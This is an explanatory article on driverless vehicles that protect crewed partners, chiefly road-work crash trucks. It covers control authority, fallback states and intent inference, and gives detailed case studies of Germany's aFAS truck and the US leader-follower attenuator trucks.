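# Autonomous Vehicles That Shield Crewed Partners: Control Authority, Role Reversal and Uncertain Human Behaviour

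## What it means for an uncrewed vehicle to shield a crewed one

Crews that repaint lines or patch asphalt on an open road often have a heavy truck moving slowly behind them. It carries a truck-mounted attenuator, a device that absorbs the energy of a crash, so that a careless driver who strays into the work zone hits the truck and not the workers. The truck's own driver is still exposed to the crash. Rubinkam (2015), in *Driverless Crash Trucks Aim to Improve Safety in Work Zones*, quotes the head of a company that builds such trucks describing their drivers as "literally waiting to be struck". Safe-D's *Automated Truck Mounted Attenuator*, a project summary from a US road-safety research programme, describes the driver's risk of injury in a crash as significant even with the device in place.

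A shield vehicle is an uncrewed vehicle whose task is to take, block or draw off a danger that would otherwise reach people in another vehicle, called its crewed partner. One example is a driverless truck that follows a crew to protect it. Navies and air forces are pursuing the same idea with boats that escort crewed ships and jets that fly beside piloted fighters.

Without a driver, the crash truck also loses a lot of information. A driver attends the morning briefing, hears the foreman on the radio and can tell when the crew is about to pack up. Software has to get this information another way or do without it, and a person must still be able to stop the truck.

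### Five ways to shield

The crash truck shields its partner by absorbing an impact. It needs little information about the partner except its position, because the danger comes from a known direction and both vehicles move slowly. At 10 km/h, a one-second error in predicting the crew's movement puts the truck less than three metres out of place.

Blocking a path is harder, because an uncrewed boat has to stay on the line between the crewed ship and the approaching craft, and that line swings whenever either of them turns. The boat needs to know the ship's position and heading, and roughly where the ship will be in a minute, at least so that it can keep out of the ship's way.

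An interceptor shields its crewed partner by going out to meet the threat. If the threat is chasing the partner, its path depends on the partner's path, so a single turn by the pilot moves the point where the interceptor would meet it. Calculating that point therefore has to take the partner's next manoeuvre into account.

A scout travels ahead to find danger before its partner reaches it. In army doctrine, a force that mainly gives early warning is called a screen, as distinct from a guard, which fights to protect the main body. The scout doesn't need second-by-second data on its partner, but it does need the intended route, because a boat that searches the wrong channel gives its partner no protection.

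A decoy draws an attack onto itself, so it must look to the attacker's sensors like the crewed partner or a more attractive target. It also needs to know the partner's planned track, because a decoy that crosses that track may lead the missile back to the crew.

One vehicle can do several of these jobs in a single trip. Roughly, the further a shield vehicle acts from its partner, in distance or time, the more it depends on what the people will do next.

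### Who holds which power

Control authority is the power to decide a given action of a vehicle. Moving, stopping, changing operating mode and using force are separate powers, and different people or programs can hold them. An operating mode is a defined state of the machine that fixes what it does by itself and which human commands it accepts.

A German protection truck for motorway hard shoulders shows how the power to move and the power to stop can be divided differently. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes a main automated mode in which software has the power to move the truck, steering it and holding it about 90 m behind the working vehicle. Commands to change mode travel between the two vehicles by radio, and *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated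 Road Vehicles* (2017) specifies that a human operator switches the truck out of manual driving. The power to stop is shared, and the truck must stop without an order if it leaves its permitted tolerances or loses the vehicle in front.

The truck is unarmed, so the question of authority to use force does not arise. On armed aircraft, that authority is usually treated separately. When the US Air Force fired a missile from an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet at a digital target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans still oversaw weapon release, whatever else the aircraft did by itself.

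Moving can be divided further, with a human choosing where the vehicle goes and software controlling how it gets there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Air Force intends these uncrewed jets to take direction from human pilots. A pilot flying a fighter can hardly steer a second aircraft by hand, so the natural way to direct it is with a tactical command, a broad order such as "patrol here" that the software turns into specific movements.

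Two parties can even hold the same power at once. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes cars in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel and sense each other's force. It contrasts these with cars in which full authority passes to the driver when the driver turns the wheel, then returns to the automation afterwards.

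Changing mode differs from the other three powers because whoever sets the mode also decides who holds them. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) uses "control authority" to mean this power to distribute control, and argues that the machine will end up with it in most human-machine teams. Its reasoning is that one member limits what the team can do and the other compensates, and that the machine is usually the one with spare capacity.

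By contrast, the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, adopted in 2026 by the UN's shipping agency, requires every such ship to have a human master in every mode, with the means to intervene. It also calls for a written description of which functions run autonomously in each mode, which agent (human or software) performs each function, which agent supervises it, and where the agents are. A similar description would be sensible for any shield vehicle. However, the code excludes warships and is not yet binding. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives forecast dates of 2030 for adopting a mandatory version and 2032 for its entry into force.

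A person can also have formal authority over a vehicle without being able to control it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) holds that an agent's ability to control should be at least as great as its authority, and its authority at least as great as its responsibility. A driver who has the final say over a self-driving car but has stopped watching the road fails the first condition. So might a road worker who has a stop button for a truck 90 m behind but is facing forward and busy with the job.

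### When the link drops

Most of these arrangements rely on commands reaching the shield vehicle. Lost link is the loss of communication between that vehicle and those who command it. Under the definition in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025), an aircraft that has lost its link performs a predictable or planned manoeuvre. If the pilot cannot control the aircraft and it is behaving unpredictably, the term is flyaway. The FAA also distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. If only the downlink works, a crew can see its shield vehicle going the wrong way but cannot correct it.

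A machine's fallback state is what it does when it can no longer do its task safely, such as stopping or flying to a set point. Under the IMO code, designers should define these states in advance and be able to test them, and the ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters one. A fallback state must also not create an intolerable risk.

This last demand is awkward for a shield vehicle because the working vehicle may keep moving after the shield stops. A halted truck will not swerve into traffic, and the German designers count standstill as the safe state. But if the working vehicle continues at 10 km/h, it will be about 170 m further up the road after one minute, with an unprotected gap behind it. A fallback state that is safe for everyone else can therefore leave the partner exposed, so warning the people in front is as much a part of it as braking.

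### Three kinds of role reversal

Role reversal is a change in which the two sides exchange places. The phrase covers three different exchanges, and they need not happen together.

One question is who leads. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review of 53 experimental papers, takes from psychology a distinction between designated leadership, which stays with one team member, and temporary leadership, which rotates. A road crew and its driverless truck have a designated leader. A boat and a ship that take turns setting the course would have a temporary one. A scout boat can run a mile ahead of a ship and still take every order from it, so the vehicle in front is not necessarily the leader.

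The roles can also reverse, so that people take risks to protect the vehicle meant to shield them. For example, a crewed ship might turn back to defend a disabled uncrewed escort boat because the boat is expensive or carries secret equipment.

The IMO code defines override as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. This definition excludes software that takes over from people on board, such as automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control of a fighter when its pilot is about to fly into the ground. The system and the pilot share one aircraft, so it is not strictly a shield vehicle, but it is the best-documented case of a machine that overrides the person it protects. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also fit the definition of a shield vehicle poorly, because they are crewed, ground-based missile launchers. They are included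 because they show that a protecting system can itself become a danger.

### State and intent

Sensors can measure the working vehicle's position and speed, but not its driver's intent, meaning what the driver is about to do and why. If the vehicle slows from 10 km/h to 6, the driver may be stopping at a pothole, preparing to leave at the next ramp, or just easing off. The readings are identical in all three cases, but the truck behind should respond differently to each.

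Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, a survey of 200 models of driver behaviour, give this a mathematical form. Each driver has a physical state x (position, orientation, velocity) and an internal state b (goals, habits, a mental picture of the surroundings). At time t the driver chooses an action u on the basis of b. The action and the laws of vehicle motion produce the next physical state. An observer then receives a reading z, which depends on the physical states of the vehicles and not on anyone's internal state. In sequence:

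bₜ → uₜ → xₜ₊₁ → zₜ₊₁

Sensors do not measure the internal state directly. They detect only the movement it causes, at least one time step later. A better sensor measures x more precisely and may detect a slight movement sooner, but it cannot reveal the internal state before the first movement.

Human teams avoid this problem by talking beforehand. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a team's shared understanding into a team model (roles and expectations) and a task model (goals and processes). Engineers can write the roles into a shield vehicle's software, but the day's plan, with all its changes, is much harder to supply. The definition of human-AI teaming that Hughes and Habli discuss requires a "mutual sharing of intents", and a truck that tracks the vehicle in front by position alone does not meet that requirement.

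### Four ways of coping

The simplest way for an uncrewed vehicle to handle a human driver's unknown intent is to repeat what the driver has already done, which requires no forecast. The driverless crash truck that the Tennessee Department of Transportation studied does this as part of a leader-follower system. A human drives the lead vehicle, which transmits its position, speed and heading as a series of "e-crumbs", and the truck follows that trail. The drawback is that a truck 90 m behind at 10 km/h reaches each spot about half a minute after the leader, and a car may have pulled over there in the meantime.

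The crewed vehicle can also send information to the uncrewed one. When passing slip roads, the German truck closes the gap to about 10 m, and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) explains that the leading vehicle then sends the current states of its actuators by radio. In the notation above, the truck receives u directly, without waiting for x to change. This helps at so short a distance, but the signal conveys only that the driver is braking, not why. The driver has to announce the reason.

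*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets aside communicated intent for ordinary traffic, on the grounds that radio links between vehicles are not yet mature. This is less of an obstacle for a shield vehicle, because its owner can fit both vehicles with the same radio. Jamming and busy crews who forget to announce their intentions are more serious problems for military pairs.

A machine can also infer a partner's intent from movement. Brown and colleagues report that machines usually do this by assigning probabilities to a short list of possible manoeuvres. The method cannot identify a manoeuvre that is not on the list.

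Alternatively, the machine can continue with something harmless until little doubt remains about what its partner will do. The delay makes almost no difference for a truck at walking pace, but an interceptor may lose its only chance to reach the pursuer in time. Often, some doubt remains until the partner has finished the manoeuvre, and by then the machine is again only following what has already happened.

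### The four questions

The answers to four questions explain how any such pair works. The questions must be asked separately for each operating mode, since the answers can differ between modes.

1. Who may move the machine, whether by steering it, setting its mode or giving it a tactical command, and who may fire if it is armed?
2. Who may stop it, and what does it do if nobody can reach it?
3. How do the roles change: who leads, who protects and who overrides?
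4. What does the machine know of the human's next action, and how does it cope with the rest?

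## The German driverless protection truck and its four operating modes

A research project called aFAS, a German abbreviation for "driverless protection vehicle for motorway work sites", developed the truck that follows German crews along the hard shoulder. The project ran from August 2014 to June 2018 with about €3.4 million from the federal economics ministry, according to *Rückendeckung* (2018), a press release from MAN Truck & Bus, the truck maker that led the project. MAN's partners were three parts suppliers, two universities, the road authority of the state of Hesse and the Federal Highway Research Institute.

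Lüpges, Kleer and colleagues (2023) cite accident reports from 13 of Germany's 16 states in *Autonome Systeme für Straßenbetriebsdienste (AETAS BAB)*, a study of automation in road maintenance. Between 1997 and 2005, maintenance crews at short-term motorway work sites were involved in 166 to 269 accidents a year, and trucks caused 57% of them. From 2000 to 2005, these accidents injured 162 workers and killed 7.

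### Nobody aboard and nobody watching

Automated vehicles on public roads at that time had a person ready to take over. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues explain why this truck would not have one in an early paper on the project, *Automatisch fahrerlos fahrendes Absicherungsfahrzeug für Arbeitsstellen auf Autobahnen (aFAS)*. A safety driver in the cab would be the person the project was meant to protect. The team also decided against having someone in the leading vehicle watch the truck constantly, because it assumed that nobody could guarantee to do so. The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) on this point.

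The truck has to monitor itself. One part of its software checks the other components and judges whether the truck can still do its job within set limits. If it cannot, the truck stops, even if nothing outside looks wrong yet.

This plan would be reckless for a car in a city, but it is more reasonable here because the truck is slow, stays on the hard shoulder and can nearly always stop where it is. Hessen Mobil (2018), the Hesse road authority, called the scenario "simple", partly because only its own trained road workers would use the truck.

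### The four modes

In Manual Mode, a driver operates the truck like any other. The driver takes it to the work site, parks it on the hard shoulder, switches it to Safe Halt and moves to the leading vehicle. The switch works only when the truck is stationary. If it worked at the convoy speed of 90 km/h, Safe Halt would brake at 4 m/s² and stop the truck in about six seconds, with traffic close behind.

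In Safe Halt, the truck brakes if it is moving and then remains stopped. Every driverless run starts in this mode. The crew in the leading vehicle orders the truck by radio to switch to either Follow Mode or Coupled Mode.

Follow Mode is for the actual work, such as mowing or cleaning. The truck stays about 90 m behind the leader. It steers by the lane marking on the left edge of the hard shoulder and uses the leader only to set its distance and speed, so it does not repeat the swerve if the leader steers around debris.

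In Coupled Mode, which is used on slip roads, the truck follows the leading vehicle at a gap of 10 m. It ignores the lane markings because these stretches are harder for its sensors to interpret, and steers by the leader's transmitted motion data instead. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* calls this a "virtual drawbar". The short gap also discourages drivers from merging between the two vehicles.

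The speed limit in both driving modes is 10 km/h plus a tolerance of 2. At 12 km/h the truck covers 3.33 m per second, so the two gaps correspond to very different delays:

- Follow Mode: 90 m ÷ 3.33 m/s = 27 seconds
- Coupled Mode: 10 m ÷ 3.33 m/s = 3 seconds

Because a car can pull in during those 27 seconds, the truck needs its own obstacle detection, and it switches to Safe Halt if something blocks its way. A delay of 3 seconds leaves much less time for the scene to change. Ten metres is still enough room to brake, since the truck needs only about 1.4 m to stop from 12 km/h when decelerating at 4 m/s².

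Only people can set the truck moving, but either they or the truck itself can stop it. The truck stops itself if it loses the radio link, runs low on fuel or has a degraded sensor.

### Why the truck stops between Follow and Coupled

The crew cannot switch directly between Follow Mode and Coupled Mode, but must go through Safe Halt. Under the work instructions, the driver of the lead vehicle has to stop before a slip road, and the truck stops behind. The crew then orders Coupled Mode, and the two vehicles pass the slip road together. Afterwards they go through Safe Halt again before Follow Mode resumes.

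The truck has to wait when it switches from Coupled to Follow, because the gap must grow by 80 m and a leader driving at 12 km/h needs 24 seconds to cover that distance while the truck stands still. When it switches from Follow to Coupled, the likely benefit of stopping is that the truck changes its source of steering information while stationary. It can check the leader's distance and motion data before it moves, and a failed check only causes a delay.

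Stolte and colleagues' hazard table supports this reading. If the truck mistakenly switches from Safe Halt to Follow or Coupled, the conditions for that mode are not met and it immediately returns to Safe Halt, so the team saw no hazard. A mistaken switch from Coupled to Follow is worse because the truck then stops on the slip road to let the gap grow.

### How the hazard analysis works

The team followed ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which companies normally keep confidential. Stolte and colleagues published theirs in full, and one of its rows shows how the method works:

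1. **Malfunction.** The truck switches from Follow to Manual Mode without an order. There is nobody in the cab.
2. **Scenario.** A line of trucks is passing in the right-hand lane. The protection truck drifts towards them at perhaps 0.4 m/s. The first truck avoids it, but the second one, whose view was blocked, clips it.
3. **Severity**, from S0 to S3. The speed difference is high but the vehicles only touch slightly, so the team chose S2.
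4. **Exposure**, from E0 to E4. The truck works on the hard shoulder on every job, which gives E4.
5. **Controllability**, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (hard to control). Drivers can normally see a slow drift and react, but the view is blocked here, so the team chose C2.
6. **Integrity level.** The three scores together give ASIL B.

ASIL, or Automotive Safety Integrity Level, runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and the lowest failure rates. Below A is QM, for "quality management", meaning that ordinary development practice is enough. In the aFAS table, if none of the three scores is zero, a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

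Controllability usually describes what the vehicle's own driver can do to prevent an accident. Because the truck's cab was empty, the team had to judge what other people on the motorway could do to prevent one.

The last step is to write a safety goal that addresses the hazard. The analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. Five of them, along with one for wanted mode changes, bear directly on the relation between the truck and its crew:

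| Safety goal | Scores behind the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unwanted mode changes | S2 E4 C2, or S3 E4 C1 | ASIL B |
| Carry out wanted, permitted mode changes | S2 E4 C2, or S3 E4 C1 | ASIL B |
| Show the crew the actual mode | S2 E4 C1 | ASIL A |
| Detect a driver's intervention | all zero | QM |
| Identify the leading vehicle | S2 E1 C2, or S3 E1 C1 | QM |
| Detect that the leader is missing | S2 E0 C2, or S3 E0 C1 | QM |

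Driver intervention gets the lowest rating because it matters only in tests, when someone is in the cab. Even if the software misses the intervention, that person can still stop the truck with the pneumatic foot brake.

The two low ratings for the leader are more surprising, since following the wrong vehicle sounds like a serious failure. The team argued that other vehicles very rarely drive along a hard shoulder at 10 km/h for any length of time. For a missing leader, it relied on the operating instructions, which forbid starting the automation without one. A tired crew could break that rule, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for scoring exposure as zero. The score makes little difference here, though, because exposure would have to rise to E3 before either goal reached even ASIL A.

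### When the crew has the wrong mode in mind

The goal of displaying the mode addresses mode confusion, in which people believe a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Even a truck that is working correctly can then become dangerous, because the crew acts on a false belief.

The team's scenario begins with the leader at a standstill and the truck behind it in Follow Mode, while the display wrongly shows Safe Halt. The crew drives on, presumably expecting the truck to stay where it is. Instead, the truck follows them onto the slip road in a mode not designed for slip roads. Its behaviour there becomes unpredictable, and it may drift into the right-hand lane.

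The same display error is harmless in Manual Mode, because a trained driver is at the wheel and would be confused only briefly, and in Safe Halt, because both vehicles are standing still. The prototype had displays in both vehicles, and Hessen Mobil's basic requirements included informing the leading driver of the truck's state.

The display's ASIL A rating looks a little low. The table describes the resulting drift into traffic in nearly the same words as for an unwanted switch to Manual Mode, but scores each of the two display scenarios one point lower, with controllability at C1 instead of C2 for the line of trucks and severity at S2 instead of S3 for cars. With matching scores, the display would have needed ASIL B. The experts may have had a reason for the difference, such as the chance that the crew notices the truck moving, but the table gives none.

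Stolte and colleagues also admit that, before the project started, a group of its experts underestimated how much work the control logic and the crew's interface would take.

### Moving the strictest rating to a simpler part

The most obvious danger is that the truck leaves the hard shoulder and enters moving traffic. An early version of the analysis covered this with a single safety goal, that the truck must not cross the shoulder marking. The goal was rated ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, and that rating applied to every component involved, including the cameras and radar that detect the marking. Building a perception system to that level would have been extremely hard.

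The team avoided this problem by splitting the hazard in two. In the first case, the steering turns beyond its permitted range, up to full lock, and the truck swings quickly across the motorway. This scores S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10 and gives ASIL D. In the second case, the steering stays within its permitted range but the truck still drifts over the line. Other drivers have more time to react, so controllability improves and the rating falls to ASIL B.

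The remedy for the first case is a limiter that stops the wheels from turning more than 3° to the left. A simple geometric model shows how much this helps. A vehicle with wheelbase L and steering angle δ drives in a circle of radius

R = L / tan δ

Assuming a wheelbase of 5 m, a steering angle of 3° gives a turning radius of about 95 m, and at 12 km/h the truck needs about four seconds to move one metre sideways. At an assumed full lock of 40°, the radius is only 6 m and the same movement takes about one second. Motorway bends have radii much larger than 95 m, so the truck can still follow the road with the limiter in place.

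A limiter is a small function that enforces one number, and *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process* describes building one to ASIL D as manageable. With that limiter in place, lane keeping, which depends on interpreting camera images in all kinds of light and weather, needs only ASIL B. The limiter does not prevent a slow drift, so lane keeping still has to work. The paper gives the example of a requirement to stay at least 0.28 m from the marking.

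For this solution, the team had to drop a planned feature that would have let the truck drive around obstacles on the shoulder by entering the right-hand lane. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a later handbook chapter on designing automated vehicles, point out that a truck with this ability could not have had a general ban on crossing the shoulder marking. The truck now stops at obstacles and waits.

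### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings rest mostly on opinion. For exposure, the consortium collected some data, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the shoulder (about once a week). The engineers present rated severity and controllability entirely on their own judgement, and their experience ranged from one year to more than ten.

Some of those judgements can change a hazard's rating. If the radio fails in Coupled Mode, the truck could stop on an acceleration lane, the one place where its fallback state, standing still, creates a danger of its own. The team scored this C0, reasoning that drivers joining the motorway are generally still at moderate speed, and a C0 automatically makes the rating QM. But these drivers are speeding up and looking over their shoulders, so a stationary truck is not trivial to avoid. At C1 the scores would add up to 7, and the hazard would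 need ASIL A.

How finely the analysts divide the scenarios can also change the result. A specific scene, such as a wet downhill bend at dusk, is rarer than "driving on the hard shoulder" and therefore gets a lower exposure score. Dividing the scenarios finely enough turns one S3 E4 C3 hazard into several S3 E2 C3 hazards, which lowers the rating from ASIL D to ASIL B without making the truck any safer. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* warns of this effect and uses deliberately coarse categories, such as weather within or outside the truck's limits.

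That paper also proposes a more systematic way to find hazards. Its method starts with a graph of all the skills the truck needs, such as detecting the marking or planning a path. It combines each skill with guide words like "absent", "wrong" or "too large" to produce possible malfunctions, then uses a database to pair these with every relevant scene. This should catch cases that people would miss in a meeting. However, the method leaves out combinations of two failures, in line with the standard, and people still have to assess each listed scene by hand.

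Stolte and colleagues doubt that their approach would work for a more capable vehicle. Even for a truck limited to one strip of asphalt and 12 km/h, they needed several rounds to get a consistent analysis. They had to extract the functions by hand from a plain-language description, and some were missing or contradictory. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios and so lead to unsafe systems. A robotaxi faces many more situations, and a few engineers with a spreadsheet seem unlikely to cover them all.

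Graubohm and Maurer describe a design process in which engineers first specify what the vehicle should do, then analyse the hazards, then look for a workable safety concept. If the engineers find none, they go back and reduce what the vehicle does before anyone spends money on a prototype, as happened with the abandoned overtaking manoeuvre. Graubohm and Maurer say that such projects really proceed this way, but concede that an ideal process would not need this backtracking.

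They also credit aFAS with analysing hazards other than broken electronics, the main concern of ISO 26262. These included operators who are unsure of the truck's mode and sensors that work as built but still fail to detect a marking. A later draft standard, ISO/DIS 21448, requires this kind of analysis. They think some risk always remains and developers should disclose it so that the public can debate how much is acceptable.

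### The demonstration and what came after

The prototype was an MAN TGM 18.340, built largely from series-production parts. It drove first on closed test tracks and then, in the second half of 2017, on closed-off motorway work sites in Hesse. After further work in Munich, it drove in moving traffic in spring 2018. During these trials, a driver in the cab could take over at any time with the steering wheel or pedals. The engineers also deliberately introduced faults to test whether the safety mechanisms responded.

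The truck's cab was empty at the public demonstration in June 2018. The person responsible sat in the leading vehicle and, as Graubohm and Maurer report, could intervene only by sending a radio command to stop. That autumn the truck won an innovation prize at the IAA, a large German vehicle fair.

The German driverless truck did not lead quickly to a product. Traton, MAN's parent company, said the next problem to solve before series production was making the technology cheaper. Five years later, Lüpges and colleagues found a more basic obstacle, which is that road maintenance is too small a market for manufacturers to develop such complex systems for it alone. They recommend spreading the cost by using a common driverless base vehicle that could carry different equipment. American states have pursued their own driverless crash trucks with a different technique.

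There is demand for an automated protection truck. As part of the same study, 26 people from road authorities, maintenance depots, research and industry compared nine possible uses of automation in November 2021. They rated a protection truck that could also work in the traffic lanes highest for both safety and efficiency. Lüpges and colleagues estimate that German motorway depots set up about 100,000 short-term work sites a year.

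They expect such a truck to take a long time to develop because it would be much harder to build. In the proposed version, the truck follows its leader to the site in Coupled Mode at 60 km/h. If the gap were still 10 m, the truck would be 0.6 seconds behind its leader instead of 3. The safe state would be a standstill in a live traffic lane. The study also lists errors in switching between modes as a risk, so the problem aFAS identified on the hard shoulder would return at higher speed.

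German law has also changed and now allows driverless vehicles on public roads, but each one needs a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate it or authorise manoeuvres at any time. The aFAS team had tried to avoid depending on a human supervisor. Lüpges and colleagues consider the demands on staff for this role a significant obstacle and call for a pilot project to test it. MAN itself moved on to freight, and Fraunhofer AISEC reports that it took part in ATLAS-L4, a project that applied the new law to driverless trucks running between logistics centres.

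Austria has a rule specifically for protection trucks. A 2024 amendment, published on gesetzefinden.at, allows developers and road operators to test them on motorways and expressways at up to 20 km/h. At up to 10 km/h, the driver may stand outside the truck but must stay close by, watch every movement and be able to intervene at any moment, so someone still has to stand beside the traffic. AustriaTech's *Testantrag nach AutomatFahrV* (2026), a guide to applying for such tests, lists only two automated functions that Austria permits in production vehicles, a parking aid and a motorway assistant.

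## Driverless crash trucks behind American road crews

Colorado began testing a driverless crash truck in 2017, while the German project was still under way. It was the first US state to do so, according to the Denver Gazette's *Self-Driving CDOT crash truck protects highway workers* (2025). Kratos, a defence contractor, supplied the truck, having adapted its military driverless technology for road work. The Kratos truck steers by a trail of positions that the vehicle in front sends it, whereas the German truck steers mostly by a lane marking.

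Even with an attenuator, a crash truck lurches forward when something hits it, and road crews call this distance the roll-ahead. The gap between the truck and the crew must therefore be longer than the roll-ahead, but if it is very long, drivers may pull into it. Kohls (2021) reports in *Autonomous Truck Mounted Attenuator (ATMA) Pilot* that keeping these distances consistent was one of the important things Tennessee's transportation department wanted from an automated truck.

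*AMR Leader-Follower System TMA Evaluation* (Brown, Edara and colleagues, 2023) describes two regular crash trucks that Missouri converted into a leader-follower pair. Both trucks have GPS receivers and exchange data over two redundant radio links. In the lead truck, one person drives and another sits at a console with a rear camera view. In the follower, a motor turns the steering wheel. Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors scan the road ahead and stop the truck if they detect an obstacle. The side sensors only warn the operator.

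### Following a path that someone has already driven

The leader sends its GPS position ten times a second, according to *Impacts of Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator (ATMA) on INDOT Work Zone Safety, Mobility* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Indiana Department of Transportation. At 10 mph (16 km/h), these electronic "crumbs" are about 1.5 feet apart, and a follower 200 feet (61 m) behind reaches each one almost 14 seconds after the leader.

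This delay makes prediction unnecessary. If the leader's driver changes lanes, the follower has the exact path well before it has to turn its own wheels. The follower has to match only the leader's speed in real time, because the gap starts to shrink as soon as the leader brakes. At 10 mph, 200 feet is plenty of room to react. Safe-D similarly argues that low speeds and convoy-like movement make automated control feasible without the cost of full autonomy.

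The trail records the leader's movements but not the reasons for them. During trash collection in Indiana, the leader stopped to pick something up and the follower stopped at its set distance behind, in the middle of an intersection. A human driver would have waited before the intersection or cleared it.

Hills and curves cause a similar problem. A crash truck protects a crew best where approaching drivers can see it early, so a human driver may wait before a bend while the crew works its way round. The follower cannot recognise such places, so Missouri's operators pause it by hand. They asked for a "pausing breadcrumb" that would convey some of the crew's intent as well as its position. The leader could drop one at the top of a hill to make the follower stop there.

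### Where the technique fails

A driverless truck that follows a leader's trail works best when the leader keeps moving. In Tennessee's 24 test scenarios, Kohls found that the system suited line painting and sweeping, but not yet stop-and-go jobs such as patching potholes.

Very slow work is also difficult. In Indiana, the follower could not stay with a crew sealing cracks at about 1 mph because the system needs to move at 4 mph or more. It stood still while the leader moved away. In Minnesota, the system had trouble below 3 mph during guardrail repairs, which Kratos fixed by adding a sensor on the drive shaft.

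The delay can also leave the crew exposed. If a service truck working on the shoulder moves into the traffic lane, the follower has to finish the trail along the shoulder before it reaches the crumbs that lead into the lane. At 10 mph, the service truck has nothing directly behind it for almost 14 seconds with a 200-foot gap, or 48 seconds with a 700-foot gap. Kratos has since added a function that lets the operator shift the follower sideways from the leader's path, which should help if the operator uses it in time.

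A path that suits the leader may be too tight for the follower. Brown and colleagues summarise closed-course tests in Florida in which the follower could make turns with a radius of 45 feet but not 25, and needed roundabouts at least 130 feet across. Indiana's truck passed 24 of its 25 closed-road tests outright. In the other test, it completed a slalom course at 5 mph but not at 10 or 15.

The trail is useful only during work. Before starting, the crew has to park the two trucks in line about 200 feet apart, connect them and then let the follower roll out. According to slides from Missouri's transportation department (MoDOT, 2019), the early system could not follow at highway speed. Somebody therefore had to get back into the follower and drive it to reach a site ten miles away. During one night shift in Missouri, the crew returned to the garage twice for more paint, so even a routine job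 can involve several switches between driverless and manual operation.

### Up to 45 seconds without GPS

When the system loses its GPS signal, it switches to dead reckoning, which means estimating the truck's position from its last known location and its movement since then. If the signal has not returned after 45 seconds, the truck stops. This is its fallback state. At 10 mph, it can travel quite far before then:

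10 mph = 14.67 feet per second

14.67 × 45 = 660 feet

This is more than three times the 200-foot gap. The follower could travel 460 feet past the point where the leader was when the signal dropped.

Over that distance, a one-degree error in the estimated heading makes the truck drift sideways by 660 × tan 1°, or about 11.5 feet, nearly the width of an American traffic lane. Most outages are shorter and most crews drive more slowly, so a typical drift should be much smaller. Still, the stop after 45 seconds only limits how long the truck drives on an estimate, and doesn't keep it in its lane until then.

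### Missouri's field results from 2022

Brown and colleagues rode with line-painting crews on two shifts and analysed the system's logs from those shifts and a third, about 12 hours in total. A driver sat in the follower on both shifts they joined. One district set the gap to 700 feet and the other to between 175 and 200 feet.

| | Southwest, July | Kansas City, July | Kansas City, October |
|---|---|---|---|
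| Time connected | 5 h 13 min | 2 h 36 min | 3 h 8 min |
| Usual gap setting | 700 ft | about 190 ft | 175 ft |
| Automatic stops per hour | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPS losses per hour | 13.61 | 9.23 | 6.06 |
| Average length of a GPS loss | 26 s | 31 s | 19 s |
| Average gap error, ignoring sign | 22 ft | 20 ft | 13 ft |

The hourly rates look more precise than they are. The figure of 0.32 comes from a single stop. The figure of 0.38 also comes from one stop, but the system never recovered from it, and the rate leaves out the last hour and two minutes of that shift.

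Bridges accounted for 52% of the GPS losses and overhead sign structures for 32%. The system sometimes switched to dead reckoning while receiving signals from as many as 18 satellites, so the number of satellites was apparently not the main problem.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a shorter gap and a software update may both reduce GPS losses. The update alone cannot explain the difference between the districts, because the Southwest trucks had received a similar one in April and still had the most losses. But the Southwest route was more urban, so the gap may not explain the difference either.

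The gap could plausibly affect how many losses each bridge causes. At the Southwest district's average speed, the follower reached each bridge about 100 seconds after the leader, so one bridge could cause two separate losses. In Kansas City in October, the follower arrived after about 21 seconds, roughly the length of one outage, so the two losses could merge into one. In the logs, some places triggered dead reckoning twice, but a proper test would require running both gaps on the same road.

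The one stop in October shows the problems a long gap can cause. The operator had paused the follower before a curve to protect it, and the gap grew to more than 1,100 feet. The connection failed, and passing drivers cut into the lane the truck was supposed to protect.

On the Southwest shift, the follower drifted left after losing GPS and drove over the fresh paint, though it stayed in its lane. Operators described worse incidents in interviews, including a truck that took an exit ramp for no apparent reason and others that veered towards or into a ditch. The cameras recorded no such incident, and the operators said the system had improved a lot since 2019. They rated it 7.4 out of 10 on average.

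The crews disagreed about whether the automated follower truck made their work safer. Some said that a person in the follower could pay more attention to traffic while the software steered. Others pointed out that the follower cannot speed up to avoid a crash. One driver had sounded the horn when a vehicle came within 100 feet, and the crews asked for a remote alarm so that someone in the lead truck could warn traffic when the follower was empty.

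### Who can stop the follower, and who can restart it

The operator in the leader can pause the follower, order an automatic stop or press an emergency button that also shuts off its engine. Emergency buttons inside the follower's cab and on its exterior let other people stop it, including workers on the ground. The follower also stops itself if it detects an obstacle, loses GPS for too long or loses both radio links.

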